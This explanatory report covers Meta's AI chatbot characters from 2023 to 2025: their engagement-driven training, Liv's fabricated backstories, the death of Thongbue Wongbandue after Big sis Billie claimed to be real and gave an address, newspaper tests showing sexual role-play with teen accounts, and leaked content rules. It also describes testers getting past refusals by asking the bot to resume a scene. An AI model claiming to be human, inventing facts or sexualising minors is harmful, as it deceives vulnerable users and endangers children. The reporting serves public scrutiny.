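# Meta's AI chatbot characters, 2023–2025: leaked content rules, minors and a death

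## Meta's chatbot characters from Billie to Liv, September 2023 to January 2025

Meta's AI characters are chatbots with names, faces and personalities, which the company began adding to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in September 2023. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had permitted romantic conversations with children, and that a cognitively impaired man had died after setting out to meet one of the characters. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize for detailing Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and AI manipulation" (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*).

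### How an AI character is made

Every character runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The model has no name or life story of its own, so someone writes instructions in ordinary language describing the character's name, manner and past. The software puts these instructions before the conversation, and the model continues the text as such a character might.

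*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the version Meta built for characters made by its users. Each time a user writes, the model receives one block of text with three parts: a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the character's instructions, and the conversation so far. A cookery coach and a confidante can run on the same model and differ only in that text.

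The model started as the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model. Meta then trained it to hold people's interest. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The chat model then learned to write replies that the second model scored highly. The engineers also chose some of the training examples using predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

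Meta tested each new version for a week on a random share of real users, measuring "breadth", roughly how regularly people engaged at all, and "depth", how much they engaged if they did. Between July 2024 and April 2025, seven of eight new versions beat the existing one, with the largest gains being 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The rate at which the characters violated instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%.

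Nie and colleagues report that automatic classifiers check a character for safety when a user creates it and check messages and replies during the chat, with human reviewers handling the doubtful cases. The engineers also counted needless refusals and "preachy" replies as faults to reduce. Classifiers enforce the rules their makers give them, so they don't block harmful content that those rules allow.

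Each character has a profile picture and appears among the user's private messages. At the launch, Platformer's *The synthetic social network is coming* described this as the same inbox people use for friends and family. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, later told Reuters that this placement makes the chatbots seem more human, because users have learned to treat those message sections as personal.

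Meta AI, the company's general assistant, is a separate product from the characters. It answers questions, searches the web and makes images, and has no invented biography. Meta wrote a few characters itself, including Billie and Liv. Users made most of the others by filling in Meta's template.

### The 2023 cast and the first Billie

Meta presented the first characters at Connect, its annual conference, in late September 2023. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, contrasted them with the single all-purpose assistants that rivals were building. Tech Brew (2023) quoted him as saying that Meta did not expect "one singular superintelligence that everyone interacts with". The launch post, Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023), announced 28 characters for a test in the United States, "all with unique backstories", and named the athletes, rappers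 and influencers who would "play and embody" some of them. Tom Brady, the American football player, became Bru, a wisecracking sports debater, and Snoop Dogg became a Dungeon Master. Going by Meta's own lists, 14 of the 28 had a celebrity's face. The other 14 included Jane Austen, a robot called Bob, a grandfather called Brian, and Liv.

Kendall Jenner, the model and reality television star, played Billie. The launch post described the character as a "No-BS, ride-or-die companion", and the account name was "yoursisbillie". The chatbot opened conversations by giving its name, calling itself the user's "older sister and confidante" and promising support with any problem, according to Horwitz (2025), *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters story that later made the character notorious. Jenner appeared in a Facebook promotion for the chatbot. According to Futurism,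 it used phrases like "no problem, boo!" and "spill the tea!"

The celebrities lent the characters mostly their looks. In a companion post listing the accounts, Meta (2023) said that the celebrities were "representing the characters, not themselves", that Meta managed the profiles and their pictures, and that its AI generated the replies to private messages. A Meta representative described the stars to Fortune (2023) as actors playing AIs, with limited and mostly physical similarities. When Fortune's reporters asked Bru for its favourite snack from Brady's own TB12 brand, the chatbot seemed unable to identify TB12. Gizmodo reported that the stars filmed some material in a studio for the profiles. Sternlicht (2023), in *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction*, cited a report in The Information that one of them was getting $5 million over two years for about six hours'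 work.

A child could find it hard to distinguish the celebrity from the character she played. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist, asked her nine-year-old daughter why Kendall Jenner's character was named Billie. "Maybe because she doesn't want people to know it's her because she's famous," the girl answered. This is a single anecdote from a parent who was already worried, but the girl's guess was reasonable, since she saw a real woman's face, a different name and chatty messages.

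Meta's safety statements at the launch were general. In its launch post, Meta promised safeguards and a slow release, and told users that their conversations would help improve the models. In its roundup of the conference, Meta (2023) added that it was tuning the models to its safety guidelines, having insiders and outside experts attack them to find weaknesses, and "programming in guardrails around inappropriate conversations". The launch post gave no rule on romance or on whether a character could claim to be a person. By November 2023, a spokesman, Kevin McAlister, had told Sternlicht about measures for teenagers: visible markers that they were talking to an AI, a guide to using it, and an alert to parents the first time a teenager chatted with a character.

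### AI Studio and the second Billie

The celebrity characters lasted less than a year. In the summer of 2024, The Information reported that Meta had scrapped them and that none had built a particularly big following, as quoted in Siegler's *RIP Meta's Celebrity AI Chatbots*. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* quotes a Meta spokesperson who said the company had learned from the characters how people use AIs "to connect and create" and called AI Studio "an evolution".

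AI Studio is the tool that handed the writing of characters to the public. Meta (2024) opened it in the United States on 29 July 2024. A user could start from a template or a blank page, choose a name, personality, tone, picture and tagline, and then keep the character private, share it with friends or publish it for anyone to find on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta's examples were harmless: a talking stress ball, a dog that gives affirmations. A second option let Instagram creators set up an AI version of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on the replies. Within about five months the tool had produced hundreds of thousands of characters, The Decoder reported. (Meta closed it to new characters, and to edits of old ones, on 10 August 2026. Existing characters stayed active.)

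In 2023, Meta's staff wrote and managed 28 personas. After the move in mid-2024, anyone in the country could write a persona's instructions, and Meta controlled the personas through the model's training and automatic screening.

Horwitz found that Meta deleted the Jenner version of Billie but left a variant running in Messenger under the name Big sis Billie, with a stylised image of a different dark-haired woman. Its greeting was word for word the same, which suggests Meta kept at least some of the original text, though the greeting alone does not show how much else carried over. Meta told Reuters that the new character was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. Thongbue Wongbandue, the man who died, was messaging this character in March 2025.

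### Liv

Some of the characters without celebrity faces also remained after the summer of 2024, largely forgotten until an interview drew attention to them again. According to the journalist Scott Nover, the Financial Times published remarks by Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president of product for generative AI, on 27 December 2024. Hayes expected AI characters to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". Pixel Envy's *Meta Envisages Social Media Filled With A.I.-Generated Users* quoted him as saying they would have "bios and profile pictures" and would make and share their own posts.

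People looking for such accounts found the ones left over from 2023 and mistook them for the new ones. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reported at the time that the accounts were well over a year old, that many of the originals had already gone, and that those remaining had posted nothing since April 2024. People could still chat with them.

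Liv attracted the most attention. The profile described Liv as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". CNN (2025) noted that it also carried the label "AI managed by Meta", and that small watermarks identified its photographs of "children" on a beach and badly iced Christmas cookies as AI-generated.

Karen Attiah, a Washington Post columnist who is Black, questioned Liv and posted the exchange as it happened. Her column *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (2025) reproduces much of it. Liv's replies described a woman named Olivia Thompson with a wife and children in suburban Chicago, a white mother of Irish and Polish descent and an African American father. Asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, the chatbot listed Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah called this digital blackface, a term for non-Black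 people's use of Black speech and imagery online.

Attiah then asked who had made it, and the chatbot described a team of twelve under a "Dr. Rachel Kim": ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. In another reply, it said the character was based on Gloria Pritchett from the sitcom *Modern Family*, who is Latina and straight. When Attiah asked why anyone should engage with something so badly conceived, it replied, "My existence currently perpetuates harm," which became its most widely quoted line.

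Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reported that users had found they could not block, restrict or report the characters. On Friday 3 January 2025, Liv's profile went blank while Attiah was still chatting with it. She said in NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025) that the messages kept working for a while, and that when she asked the chatbot about the deletion, it replied that her criticism was the cause.

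Meta gave a different explanation. Its spokeswoman Liz Sweeney said that the accounts came from the 2023 test and were "managed by humans", and that Meta had found a bug that stopped users from blocking them and was "removing those accounts to fix the issue". The A.V. Club's *Meta says the crappy AI bots going viral this week* carried the statement. "Managed by humans" fits the 2023 post if it refers to the profiles and their pictures, since Meta had said from the start that its AI wrote the private replies. Users did run into the bug, but it is unclear whether it was the only reason for the removal, because Meta had left the accounts up for months and took them down on the day that press attention peaked. Axios reported that Meta removed Liv and 27 others, which cannot be the number for that day if the celebrity profiles had gone the previous summer. CNN reported that Meta removed "several"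 accounts.

Much of the coverage treated the chatbots' replies as confessions. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) described Liv, under the name "Liz", and Grandpa Brian, a chatbot that a CNN journalist had questioned. Brian's first replies traced its identity to a real man of that name and 99 others, but later ones called the biography entirely fictional. When the journalist asked whether the aim was profit for Meta, the chatbot agreed, then compared its grandfatherly love to "cult leaders' tactics".

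A chatbot's account of who built it is unreliable. In the design that Nie and colleagues describe for the later characters, the model draws on its training, its instructions and the conversation, none of which contains a staff list unless someone put one there. When asked who built it, the model still answers, and the persona and the direction of the questions shape what it says. An accusing question tends to get an apologetic reply. Max, the chef character, filled gaps in the same way in 2023, when it recommended restaurants that do not exist to a father who was testing it.

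Liv gave other users an Italian American or an Ethiopian Italian background. When Attiah confronted it with the contradiction, the chatbot replied that Dr. Kim's team had given it "demographic guessing tools" and treated white as the neutral identity. That would be a serious finding about Meta if true, but a handful of screenshots cannot establish it. A model chooses its words partly at random and in response to the conversation, so it will produce different backstories even without such a tool. Attiah warned readers not to take the output as fact, though she thought the claim about an all-non-Black team had "an element of truth" about the technology industry. Confirming either claim would take evidence from outside the chat, such as the written instructions or the names of the people who worked on Liv.

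The transcripts are, however, good evidence of what Meta's product sent to its users. An account run by the company presented invented details about itself as fact, and the details varied from user to user.

### Zuckerberg's case for AI friends

By early 2025 the celebrity characters had failed and Liv had embarrassed the company, but Meta continued with chatbot characters. Zuckerberg publicly argued for this in April 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more", perhaps 15. He gave no source for either figure and was plainly guessing at the second. He said AI companions would "probably not" replace friendships in person, which are better when people can have them, but that many people feel lonelier than they would like. He thought the stigma around such companions would fade as society found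 words to explain their value.

Behind this lay a view about who should judge. Zuckerberg said that people know what is valuable in their own lives, and that when a designer thinks a habit is bad and the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right. Ruling things out in advance "often cuts off value". (In private, two people told Horwitz, he had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.)

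Patel mostly shared this outlook but questioned whether people who use TikTok would say they are happy with how much time they spend on it. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want. That answer matters because Meta was training its character model to raise engagement. Training for engagement also trains for benefit if people return to a chatbot because it does them good. If they return for other reasons, it makes the chatbot better at keeping them, and the measures of breadth and depth would not show the difference.

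404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* was blunter, accusing Zuckerberg of overlooking the deceptive and harmful companions already on Meta's platform. Deception matters more to the argument than he acknowledged, because users can judge what a companion is worth only if they know it is software.

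## The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, March 2025

On 25 March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from Piscataway, New Jersey, left home to visit a woman in New York. He seems not to have known that the woman, Big sis Billie, was a Meta chatbot. He died on 28 March.

Nearly everything public about the case comes from Horwitz, who interviewed Wongbandue's wife Linda and daughter Julie and obtained the chat transcript from the family. He said on the Australian podcast 7am, in the episode *Meta AI killed my relative* (2026), that he first heard of the death in a message from a member of the extended family. Later accounts mostly repeat his article. It is the only report behind the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025), and *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law journal article that opens with the case, cites nothing else for the facts. The chat took place on Facebook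 Messenger, though some retellings put it on Instagram.

### The events of 25 March

Wongbandue was 76. He had recovered physically from a 2017 stroke, but his family said he never regained the concentration to cook professionally or even at home. Apart from seeing his family, he socialised mainly on Facebook, where he often stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Linda had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

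On the morning of 25 March, Linda found Wongbandue packing to see a friend in New York, where he had not lived for decades. He would not say who the friend was, and she suspected that someone was luring him there to rob him. Julie tried to talk him out of it by phone. Linda took him to the hardware store to distract him, and later hid his phone. In the early evening his son called the police. According to Linda, the officers said they could not stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket. The police department did not answer Reuters' questions about the visit.

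He set off for the railway station at 8.45 pm, jogging with a wheeled suitcase. The family watched the AirTag travel about two miles and stop beside a Rutgers University car park in New Brunswick a little after 9.15. Then its location jumped to a hospital emergency room. Wongbandue had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse after 15 minutes but later confirmed that he was brain dead. The family decided to end life support.

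They had looked through his phone the day after the fall. Big sis Billie was at the top of his Messenger inbox.

### The transcript

The conversation is about a thousand words long, of which Horwitz's article quotes fewer than 200. Nobody knows how Wongbandue came across the character. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot treated it as the start of a conversation. Julie said that every message it sent after that was flirtatious and ended in heart emojis.

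Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as his sister. He invited her to visit him in the United States and promised her a wonderful time that she would never forget. Horwitz told 7am that Wongbandue seemed to think she lived overseas. The chatbot replied that he was making it blush, and asked whether this was "a sisterly sleepover" or he was "hinting something more". His promise was more likely hospitality, since he was writing to someone he called his sister, but it could be read as innuendo, and a model playing a flirtatious character would tend to read it that way.

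In often garbled messages, Wongbandue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke, was confused and liked the chatbot. He wrote, "I am not going to die before I meet you." The chatbot answered that it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested that they wait and see, and meet first. The chatbot asked whether it should come to New Jersey that weekend. He put this off and offered to visit the chatbot instead. It replied that it was only 20 minutes' drive away and could leave its apartment door unlocked.

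Wongbandue asked if Billie was kidding and wrote that he was going to have a heart attack. He then asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him the address 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, New York City, and the door code BILLIE4U, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

The address looks like a placeholder from an American sample form. The model probably made it up because an address fit the conversation, just as Max, the chef character, made up restaurants. It probably claimed to be real for a similar reason. A model playing an older sister tends to answer as a human sister would unless its training or instructions prevent it, and Meta's internal rules did not restrict claims to be real.

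In an interview for Hendrix's *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (2025), Horwitz said that the chatbot was the only party directly pushing physical romance. The quoted messages support this, since the chatbot made the first romantic suggestion, said it loved him, named a weekend and brought up the kiss.

The plan to meet was a little more mutual than Horwitz's article implies, since the chatbot did not suggest it unprompted. Wongbandue first mentioned a visit, offered to travel and asked for the address. The chatbot could have replied at any of those points that there was nobody to meet, but each time it made the meeting more definite.

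### What he saw on the screen

Meta put a notice at the top of the chat: "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." The chatbot's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed visible under Billie's name, in smaller type than the name.

Billie's profile picture had a blue check mark beside it, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic. The mark was accurate in the sense that the account was Meta's own character, but it would mislead someone who took it to mean that Billie was who she said she was. The conversation appeared just above Wongbandue's chats with family and friends in Thailand. Those friends were many time zones away and, like Billie, reached him mostly by text on a phone.

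The labels worked better for some people than for others. When Julie saw the conversation, she immediately told her mother that it was an AI. "It's a what?" Linda replied. Linda had no reported cognitive impairment and was looking at the screen for clues, but she evidently did not understand the "AI" label. The opening notice was clearer, but readers still had to know what "generated by AI" means, and it did not state that Billie did not exist.

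Livia Garofalo, a researcher at Data & Society, argued in Hendrix's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that an opening disclaimer is not enough when the rest of the interface looks like a chat with friends. She wanted firm and frequent reminders, especially for people who have trouble telling what is real.

### Whether the chatbot caused his death

The death certificate gives the cause of death as "blunt force injuries of the neck" and does not record why he was out that night. The chatbot caused his death, in the everyday sense, only if he would have stayed at home without its messages and the journey led to the fall.

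There is good evidence that the chatbot's messages prompted his trip. His family first checked his calls and texts and found no other friend in New York. The transcript contains an invitation and an address there, and he packed a suitcase and headed for the train. No other explanation has come to light, although he never told his family whom he was going to see and Horwitz's article does not date the messages.

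Julie said she could accept that the chatbot told her father what he wanted to hear, "but why did it have to lie?" She thought he would probably not have believed that someone was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The best evidence for this is that he kept asking the chatbot whether it was real, and a truthful answer could have confirmed his doubts.

His condition counts against Julie's argument. The family spent a whole day trying to dissuade him and failed, and he might have ignored or forgotten a "no" from Billie too. But the family did not know about Billie and so could not tell him that she was a computer program, which makes Julie's "probably" seem about right.

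The chatbot's messages were probably necessary for Wongbandue's death, but far from sufficient. He was 76 and hurrying through the dark with a suitcase when he fell, and Horwitz's article cites no witness who saw what caused the fall. He could have fallen the same way going to see a real friend. Horwitz told Hendrix that there was unquestionably "a lot of bad luck" in the death, but added that a product offered to three billion people was going to produce a few tragedies.

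Legal responsibility is even harder to establish. Robert Mahari of Stanford's Codex Center, whom Hendrix also consulted, pointed out that this kind of harm comes from what users go on to do in the real world, so the causal chain from the chatbot to the injury is complicated. He expected design rules to work better than liability.

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the family has sued Meta, and no court or regulator has ruled on the company's responsibility for the death. The lawsuits that Browning mentions alongside the case concern other companies' chatbots. According to Mercer Times' *AG Platkin leads coalition*, a December 2025 letter from 42 attorneys general links the chatbot's invitation to the fatal fall, but the letter is a demand for safeguards, not a legal finding.

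### Reuters' test four months later

Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters to check whether they still behaved the same way. They moved from small talk to questions about the user's love life and routinely offered themselves as love interests unless the reporter firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting in person, without prompting, and said they were real. Big sis Billie proposed a date at Blu33, a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. These chats suggest that the bot's behaviour with Wongbandue was not simply a result of his garbled messages.

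Horwitz does not say how many chats there were or how often each behaviour appeared, so the test cannot show how common these behaviours were among Meta's users. The test does make a one-off malfunction an unlikely explanation.

Alison Lee, the former Meta researcher who criticised the placement of chatbots among personal messages, now directs research and design at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit. Its guidelines on chatbots for children caution against bots that pretend to be real people, claim a special connection with the user or start sexualised interactions. Big sis Billie did at least the first two with Wongbandue. Lee objected to the incentives behind such products, saying the best way to keep people using a product is to exploit their deep wish to be noticed and approved of. She did not object to people using chatbots for advice or to rant about their day. She left Meta in 2023, before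 the company retired the Jenner version of Billie, so her comments are an expert's view of the business rather than an insider's account of the character.

Linda thought a digital companion might help depressed people her age, but asked what right Meta had to put "this romantic thing" into social media.

Meta declined to comment on the death or to answer Reuters' questions about why it lets its chatbots tell users they are real people or start romantic conversations. Its only reported comment on the character was that it was not Kendall Jenner.

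### The New York and Maine disclosure laws

Horwitz's article mentioned that New York and Maine had passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. After the article was published, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wrote that "we require chatbots to disclose they're not real", as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *76-year-old man dies after trying to meet Kendall Jenner-inspired chatbot*. Neither law was in force yet; Maine's took effect in September 2025 and New York's on 5 November.

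The New York law, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), covers "AI companions", meaning systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship. These systems remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Browning notes that private individuals cannot sue under the law.

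The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies to any chatbot used in trade and commerce, but only where it might mislead a "reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. A clear and conspicuous notice is enough to comply. It is debatable whether a free chat on Messenger counts as commerce. The reasonable-consumer test also fits Wongbandue's case poorly, because he was losing his ability to reason.

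Neither law could have protected Wongbandue, who died before they took effect. New York's also covers only people using a companion within the state, and he lived in New Jersey. A New Jersey bill requiring a similar notice, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4732* (2026), was not introduced until March 2026 and was still in committee that June.

Even if New York's rules had applied, they might not have changed much. A thousand words of chat takes far less than three hours, so he would have seen the repeat notice only if he had kept the conversation going much longer than that many words usually takes. The opening notice might have helped, because it would have been plainer than Meta's and he would have seen it again if he came back on another day. But the chatbot could still have told him afterwards that it was real, which is why Mahari doubted that a one-line disclaimer would be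 enough.

Assemblymember Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people know they are talking to an AI but start treating it as human, and that the reminder is meant to interrupt this growing attachment. Wongbandue, however, was trying to find out whether Billie was human at all. Horwitz told Hendrix that the family believed a chatbot should answer that question with a plain no, whatever disclaimer appears at the top. Neither law expressly requires this.

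A separate New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, has stronger wording. It would require a notice in large type stating that the companion is "a computer program and not a human being", and it would let injured people sue. But the right to sue covers only self-harm and harm "by another", so it might not apply to a fall on the way to a train, like Wongbandue's.

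## Tests with minors' accounts and the leaked content rules, April to August 2025

The Wall Street Journal, where Horwitz then worked, was already testing how Meta's chatbots talked to children when Wongbandue died. It published the results in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) on 26 April, less than four months before Reuters published Meta's internal rules. The rules showed how much of the chatbots' behavior with minors in those tests Meta had told its staff to accept.

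### The Wall Street Journal's tests

The Journal's testers held hundreds of conversations over several months, starting in January 2025. Some used accounts registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, some gave an age under 18 during the chat, and some posed as adults talking to characters presented as minors. They talked to both Meta AI and characters that users had made in AI Studio.

Both would take part in sexual role-play with users who appeared to be minors, and sometimes steered the conversation there. Meta AI did so with the 13-year-olds' accounts even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often worked the user's age into the story, for instance by planning how to keep parents from finding out.

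Meta AI could also speak in the voices of John Cena, Kristen Bell and Judi Dench, under deals worth up to seven figures. People familiar with the deals said Meta had promised the actors not to use their voices in sexual conversations. In Cena's voice, the chatbot acted out a sexual scene with a user who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Another tester set up a scene with a 17-year-old fan and asked what would happen if a police officer walked in. The chatbot described Cena's arrest for statutory rape and the end of his career.

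The Journal took the arrest scene as a sign that the bots were aware of doing something wrong and illegal. A model can write a plausible arrest scene without that awareness, but the scene shows that the model had the information it needed to recognise a crime. The fault therefore lay in what Meta had trained or allowed it to do.

Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, for example to building a snowman. The testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

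Most of the user-made characters the Journal tried, all of which Meta recommended as "popular", would play out sexual scenarios with adults. One, presented as a 12-year-old boy, promised not to tell its parents that it was dating a man. In February the Journal sent Meta transcripts from a sexualised schoolgirl character, which was still available two months later. Another character, supposedly a high-school student, told a reporter in Oakland that it lived there too and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of him.

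Fast Company had reported in February 2025 that AI Studio hosted many sexually suggestive characters, including some designed to be underage. *How Dr Strange entered my DMs*, an article about chatting with Instagram's characters, cites that report as evidence of poor moderation.

### Meta's objection

A Meta spokesman told the Journal that its use of the product was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they’re happy to make things*, pointed out that Meta did not deny that the chatbots had behaved as the Journal reported.

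The objection has some force because the testers were looking for bad behaviour, they sometimes had to push past refusals, and the Journal did not count how many of its conversations turned sexual. Meta said that in ordinary use, sexual content made up 0.02% of AI responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, which credits TechCrunch.

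That is one response in 5,000. The total includes every answer about homework or football, and a single sexual conversation can run to dozens of responses, so the figure doesn't measure how many teenagers had such conversations. It also depends on what Meta counted as sexual. If Meta used registered ages, the figure also leaves out teenagers who had signed up as adults.

The claim about hours of manipulation appears to conflict with what Meta's own staff had found. One employee wrote in an internal note that in multiple red-teaming cases (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even when told that the user was 13.

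Meta nevertheless made a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers, and it sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. In the days before publication, Meta AI still often went along with sexual scenarios when users said they were underage, probably because the new limit was based on the age on the account. That limit would not protect children who had signed up with a false age.

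### Zuckerberg's complaints about safety limits

The Journal's sources traced the chatbots' lax limits to the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, where contestants tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave. This was much harder to do with Meta's chatbot than with its rivals', but Meta's was also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the limits and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised characters presented as minors, and give minors access to chatbots that would act out sexual fantasies with them.

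In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg asked managers why Meta restricted the bots' conversations so tightly. According to employees, he said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." He initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companion characters to older teenagers. Late that year, after safety staff had enlisted more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teenage accounts from user-made characters. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

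Most of this comes from unnamed sources, though the Journal also cites documents from the time for the decision on teenagers' accounts. In the Reuters reporting that The Pulitzer Prizes reproduce, two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg, in meetings with senior executives in 2024, complained that the chatbots were boring and scolded product managers for moving too cautiously. They may be the same people who spoke to the Journal. Meta had no comment on the Reuters account.

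### The Content Risk Standards

Horwitz moved to Reuters in the summer of 2025 and kept working on the subject. On 14 August he published the contents of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried the story. The document defined which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's generative AI products. It covered Meta AI as well as the characters. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

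One entry that Horwitz described to Hendrix consisted of a sample prompt, a reply listed as acceptable, and a sentence explaining why. The document warned that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", and Horwitz explained that the label meant Meta would not adjust the model to prevent them. Meta was also training the product to be engaging. If the rules accept a flirtatious reply, staff have no reason to train it away, and training for engagement may well make it more common.

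The Standards' main rule on minors was that it is "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or ...". The sample replies listed as acceptable included romantic role-play with a minor that involved physical intimacy, and admiring remarks about the body of a child described in the prompt as eight years old.

The Standards prohibited describing a child under 13 in terms that indicate the child is sexually desirable. They also prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

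The first limit protected only children under 13, which is odd because Meta's chatbots were open only to users aged 13 and over. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Meta's AI Chatbot* concludes that Meta thought it acceptable to describe 13- to 17-year-olds in terms of their sexual desirability.

That reading is an inference, though a natural one for a contractor using the document to judge replies. Reuters quoted only a small part of the 200 pages, and no quoted passage expressly permits such descriptions of teenagers. The permission for romantic conversations is explicit.

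### The other rules

The Standards barred Meta AI from encouraging people to break the law and from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend". But they allowed a chatbot to tell someone that advanced colon cancer is typically treated with healing crystals. The stated reason was that Meta had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A patient might find such a statement as persuasive as a recommendation.

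The leaked rules prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under that exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The rules also allowed it to write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added a disclaimer saying the claim was untrue.

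Under the Standards, a disclaimer was not enough to make an image of a public figure acceptable. They required Meta AI to refuse requests for a naked image of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The Standards allowed some violent images. Meta AI could show a boy punching a girl, or adults, including elderly people, being punched or kicked, but not gore or death.

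Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them, both of which Big sis Billie did with Wongbandue. This seems unlikely to have been an oversight, because the writers had considered how to deflect requests for topless pictures of a pop star, and a chatbot claiming to be human is a much more obvious risk of giving software a name and a face.

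Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School and studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would accept some of this material, such as the passage on race and intelligence. She distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and one that produces it. She told Reuters that the law has no answers yet, but "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

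Meta's rules also treated its own output differently from users' content, though not always more strictly. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of Swift that Meta AI was not allowed to make. But he had no doubt that Meta would forbid a human user from sending a child the kind of messages that the Standards allowed a chatbot to send.

### Whether the rules were a mistake

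Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said that Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change the other passages that Reuters had raised, including those allowing false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to share the revised document.

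Parts of this are plausible. A lawyer or ethicist who signs off on 200 pages may not have read every example, and a senior executive is unlikely to have looked closely at the one about an eight-year-old and approved it. The employee's note about red-teaming also shows that Meta had some rules against inappropriate content for children, since the AI was breaking them.

The general permission for romance is harder to explain as a mistake, because it appeared in a document that staff and contractors used to train the models and that three departments had approved. It is also consistent with the exemption for romantic role-play that the Journal's sources described. Those sources said that staff had warned at the time about the effect on minors. Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement.

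By April, Meta knew that a national newspaper had found its chatbots engaging in sexual role-play with children's accounts. After the company's fix, Meta AI could still engage in romantic role-play as far as kissing with registered teenagers, which is roughly where the Standards drew the line between romance and sexual acts. Meta left the permission for such romance in the document until Reuters asked about it in August.

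Two weeks after Stone used the word "erroneous", another Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, undercut it when she announced new limits for teenagers. She acknowledged that the chatbots could previously talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance in ways that Meta had considered appropriate, according to *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* (Zeff, 2025).

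The worst examples may well have been drafting errors, but allowing romantic conversations with teenagers looks like a policy that Meta abandoned once it became public. It is not publicly known who wrote the passages or whether any senior executive read them.

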